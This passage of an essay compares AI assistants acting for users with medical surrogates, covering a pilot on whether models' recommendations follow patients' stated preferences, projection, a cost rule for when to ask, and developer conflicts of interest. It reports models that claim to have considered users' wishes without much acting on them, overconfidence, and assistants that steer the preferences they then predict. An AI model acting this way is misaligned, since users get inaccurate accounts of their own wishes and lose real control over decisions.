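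The models acknowledged the preference every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. That is 13 to 27% of the largest possible shift. The paper also gives a figure of 3 to 7%, which does not fit its own index. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. This 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of any preference the patient stated, so the advice a patient receives could depend more on which model her doctor used than on her stated wishes.

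This small pilot ran each case once, and the models rated their own recommendations. It had no standard for how much the recommendations should have changed. A patient who wants to take part in decisions, for example, may not need a different treatment. Even so, an assistant's statement that it has considered a user's wishes is weak evidence that it acted on them. A better test is to reverse the stated preference and see whether the recommendation changes. Making one of the models list the patient's values before answering did not make it more responsive to them.

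### What relatives and directives suggest

The medical studies tested relatives and documents, so applying their results to AI assistants relies on analogy. The analogy is more convincing for some lessons than for others.

Language models do something fairly close to projection. A relative who lacks information about a patient's wishes may substitute his own, and a model that lacks information about a user may give a typical answer. In Park and colleagues' test, the answers of a model given only demographic facts agreed with the person's 61% of the time, but with those of a model given no information about the person 75% of the time. With interview and survey data, the pattern reversed, to 73% agreement with the person and 64% with the uninformed model. Developers should therefore measure accuracy separately for users whose wishes are uncommon. The analogy is limited because relatives often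 have something in common with the patient, whereas a model's typical answer has no such connection with a particular user.

Assistants can also adopt the courts' principle of demanding more proof when a mistake would be worse. If wrongly deleting a folder is 19 times as bad as wrongly keeping it, an assistant should be at least 95% sure that the user would want it deleted before deleting it (19/(19 + 1)). But somebody has to choose that ratio. A judge's standard of proof is public and the losing side can appeal, but a developer could build its choice into the software's default settings, where few users would see it. A single setting also would not suit both a photographer and someone who never looks at old files.

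Experience with directives is a reason to be careful with old instructions, because seriously ill patients often change their answers and people write directives before they know the facts. Similarly, a user who wrote "always book the cheapest flight" as a student may not want that ten years later, when she has a salary and a bad back. But an old statement can be much better evidence than a new prediction. In Ahn's data, a month-old answer to the same question recovered nearly six times as much of what was distinctive about a person as the model did. An assistant should therefore keep the instruction, record its date, and check it with the user when her circumstances change or the stakes rise, rather than quietly replace it with a guess.

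Patients differ greatly in how much leeway they give, and users probably do too, so no single default would suit everyone. An assistant can ask for finer distinctions than Sehgal's team asked of dialysis patients. For example, a user might let it choose any hotel under $150 a night but never let it buy a non-refundable ticket. But people can grant leeway without knowing how often the assistant makes mistakes, or click through a permission screen just to get past it. And leeway that users grant for their own good, as the dialysis patients did, does not cover a departure from their instructions that benefits the developer.

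### When should an assistant ask?

Asking prevents mistakes but interrupts the user, and an assistant that asks about everything saves her little work. A simple rule weighs one cost against the other. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, *L* the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of asking. If it acts, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks and the answer is correct, the loss is only *c*. It should therefore ask when

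(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

The rule is inferred from the same reasoning about costs that applied to the courts. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose interrupting the woman costs her the equivalent of $1.

| Decision | *p* | *L* | (1 − *p*)*L* | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable ticket | 90% | $300 | $30 | Yes |
| Non-refundable ticket | 99% | $300 | $3 | Yes |
| Aisle or window seat, one flight | 80% | $3 | $0.60 | No |
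| Aisle or window seat, next ten flights | 80% | $30 | $6 | Yes, once |

An assistant needs to be more than 99% sure to act on the ticket without asking, but 80% is enough for a single seat. The last row shows that an assistant should sometimes ask about a small matter because one answer can settle many later decisions.

The rule also shows the value of being able to undo a mistake. Suppose that the airline gives refunds for a day, that the woman has a 90% chance of noticing a wrong booking in time, and that the trouble of cancelling is equivalent to losing $5. The expected loss from a wrong booking falls from $300 to $34.50 (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 300). At 98% confidence, (1 − *p*)*L* falls from $6 to $0.69, so the assistant should book the ticket without asking. It should also tell her immediately, because that makes her more likely to notice a mistake.

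A user's answer can be wrong too, particularly if she lacks a relevant fact. Let *q* be the probability that her answer matches her informed wishes. Asking then leaves an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*, so it is worthwhile when (*q* − *p*)*L* > *c*. If the assistant asks only "Shall I book the cheapest flight?", the woman may say yes because she has forgotten the dinner, and *q* will be low. It can raise *q* by telling her that the cheapest flight arrives too late for the dinner and that an earlier one costs $80 more. Doctors similarly explain the options before asking a patient to choose. The wording can still steer her, as it can in supported decision-making.

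Her answer is a decision as well as evidence, as Funer and Hempeler argue about directives, so the assistant should not override it even when *q* is lower than *p* and the formula seems to favor the prediction. If she hears about the dinner and still chooses the cheap flight, the assistant should book it. Some decisions are also worth making for oneself. If choosing is worth *v* to her, and her answer is assumed to be correct as in the original rule, the assistant should ask when (1 − *p*)*L* + *v* > *c*. Then even if the assistant could perfectly predict what she would say in her wedding toast, that would not justify sending it without asking.

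The rule also needs an accurate *p*. If an assistant puts its confidence at 99.8% when it is right 95% of the time, it will calculate an expected loss of $0.60 on the ticket and book it, although the true expected loss is $15. The kidney study gives some reason to worry about such overconfidence. Models rarely answered that they needed more information when the researchers gave them that option. Training on human decisions made models choose a coin flip more often, but mostly not in the cases where people had chosen one. Developers therefore need to test whether an assistant asks in the right cases as well as how often it asks.

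### When nobody can answer

An unconscious patient cannot answer questions, so *c* is in effect infinite and the surrogate can only compare the harms of the possible mistakes, as the courts did for Nancy Cruzan. Earp and colleagues point out that even a patient who recovers may not answer as she would have before the illness. Many of the hardest problems in surrogate decision-making arise because nobody can correct the surrogate on the patient's behalf, whereas a user can usually correct her AI assistant the same day.

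Some patients can be asked later, and for them *c* is the burden of waiting, such as the bookkeeper's extra weeks with a tube in her nose.

AI assistants can face this problem when a user is briefly unreachable. If a user is in the air when her connecting flight is cancelled, her assistant may have ten minutes to claim the last seat on another one. It should prefer an option she can reverse, such as a refundable ticket, and when she lands, it should explain what it did. The problem is harder if a user develops dementia and keeps agreeing to her assistant's suggestions, because she may no longer understand what she is agreeing to. Continuing to treat her answers as informed choices could do great harm, so a human surrogate should become involved at that point.

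### Where the comparison breaks down

An assistant's task is easier than a surrogate's because the assistant can ask the user. But other differences leave users less protected than patients. These differences are inferred from how the two arrangements work, not from studies comparing them.

Users can't correct mistakes they never see. The woman will notice if she arrives after the dinner, but not if her assistant leaves a better flight off the list or files a friend's message where she never looks. In those cases the rule for asking will underestimate *L*, because it depends on her catching the error. Her assistant could reduce this problem by recording what it rejected and why, and occasionally showing her a sample.

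A surrogate has legal authority to decide, and doctors and courts can challenge a decision that departs from the patient's wishes or interests. An assistant has only the permissions that its user, or someone responsible for the user, has given it. A relative also shares a life with the patient, remembers her when she was well, and has to live with the decision. These ties do not always lead to better choices, since a daughter may ignore her mother's wishes because she is afraid of losing her. But patients often choose a relative because they trust that person, however well the relative predicts their wishes, so accurate predictions alone would not give an assistant the same claim to decide.

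Developers have commercial interests in what their assistants do. Medicine treats a surrogate's financial stake, such as Michael Schiavo's possible inheritance, as a reason for concern. A developer that earned a commission on flights would have a similar but smaller conflict of interest in every booking. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that systems often give users what their clicks suggest they want, and connects the pursuit of "engagement" with harm to society. A developer that profits from clicks has little incentive to find out whether users would endorse those clicks on reflection.

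One model's mistakes can also affect many users. Relatives often mispredict patients' wishes, but each family makes its own mistakes. If an assistant overpaid by $5 on 1% of ten million bookings, users would lose $500,000, though no one would lose enough to bother complaining. The same users might lose repeatedly if the model misjudged people like them. However, a developer that finds a shared error can correct it for everyone, which isn't possible when families make separate mistakes. That depends on outsiders being able to look for errors that the developer has little reason to find.

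A system can also change the wishes it predicts. Suppose 40% of users would choose an airline's premium fare on their own, and an assistant recommends it to everyone. If a third of the other 60% accept, the assistant will appear to be right 60% of the time instead of 40%, although it has learned nothing about any user. If developers then train it on those choices, the next version will treat the premium fare as what most people want. The same problem arises more slowly in medicine, where a patient may come to approve of a treatment because she has lived with it. Developers could measure the effect by asking a random group of users to choose before they see any recommendation, then comparing their choices with those of users who saw one first.
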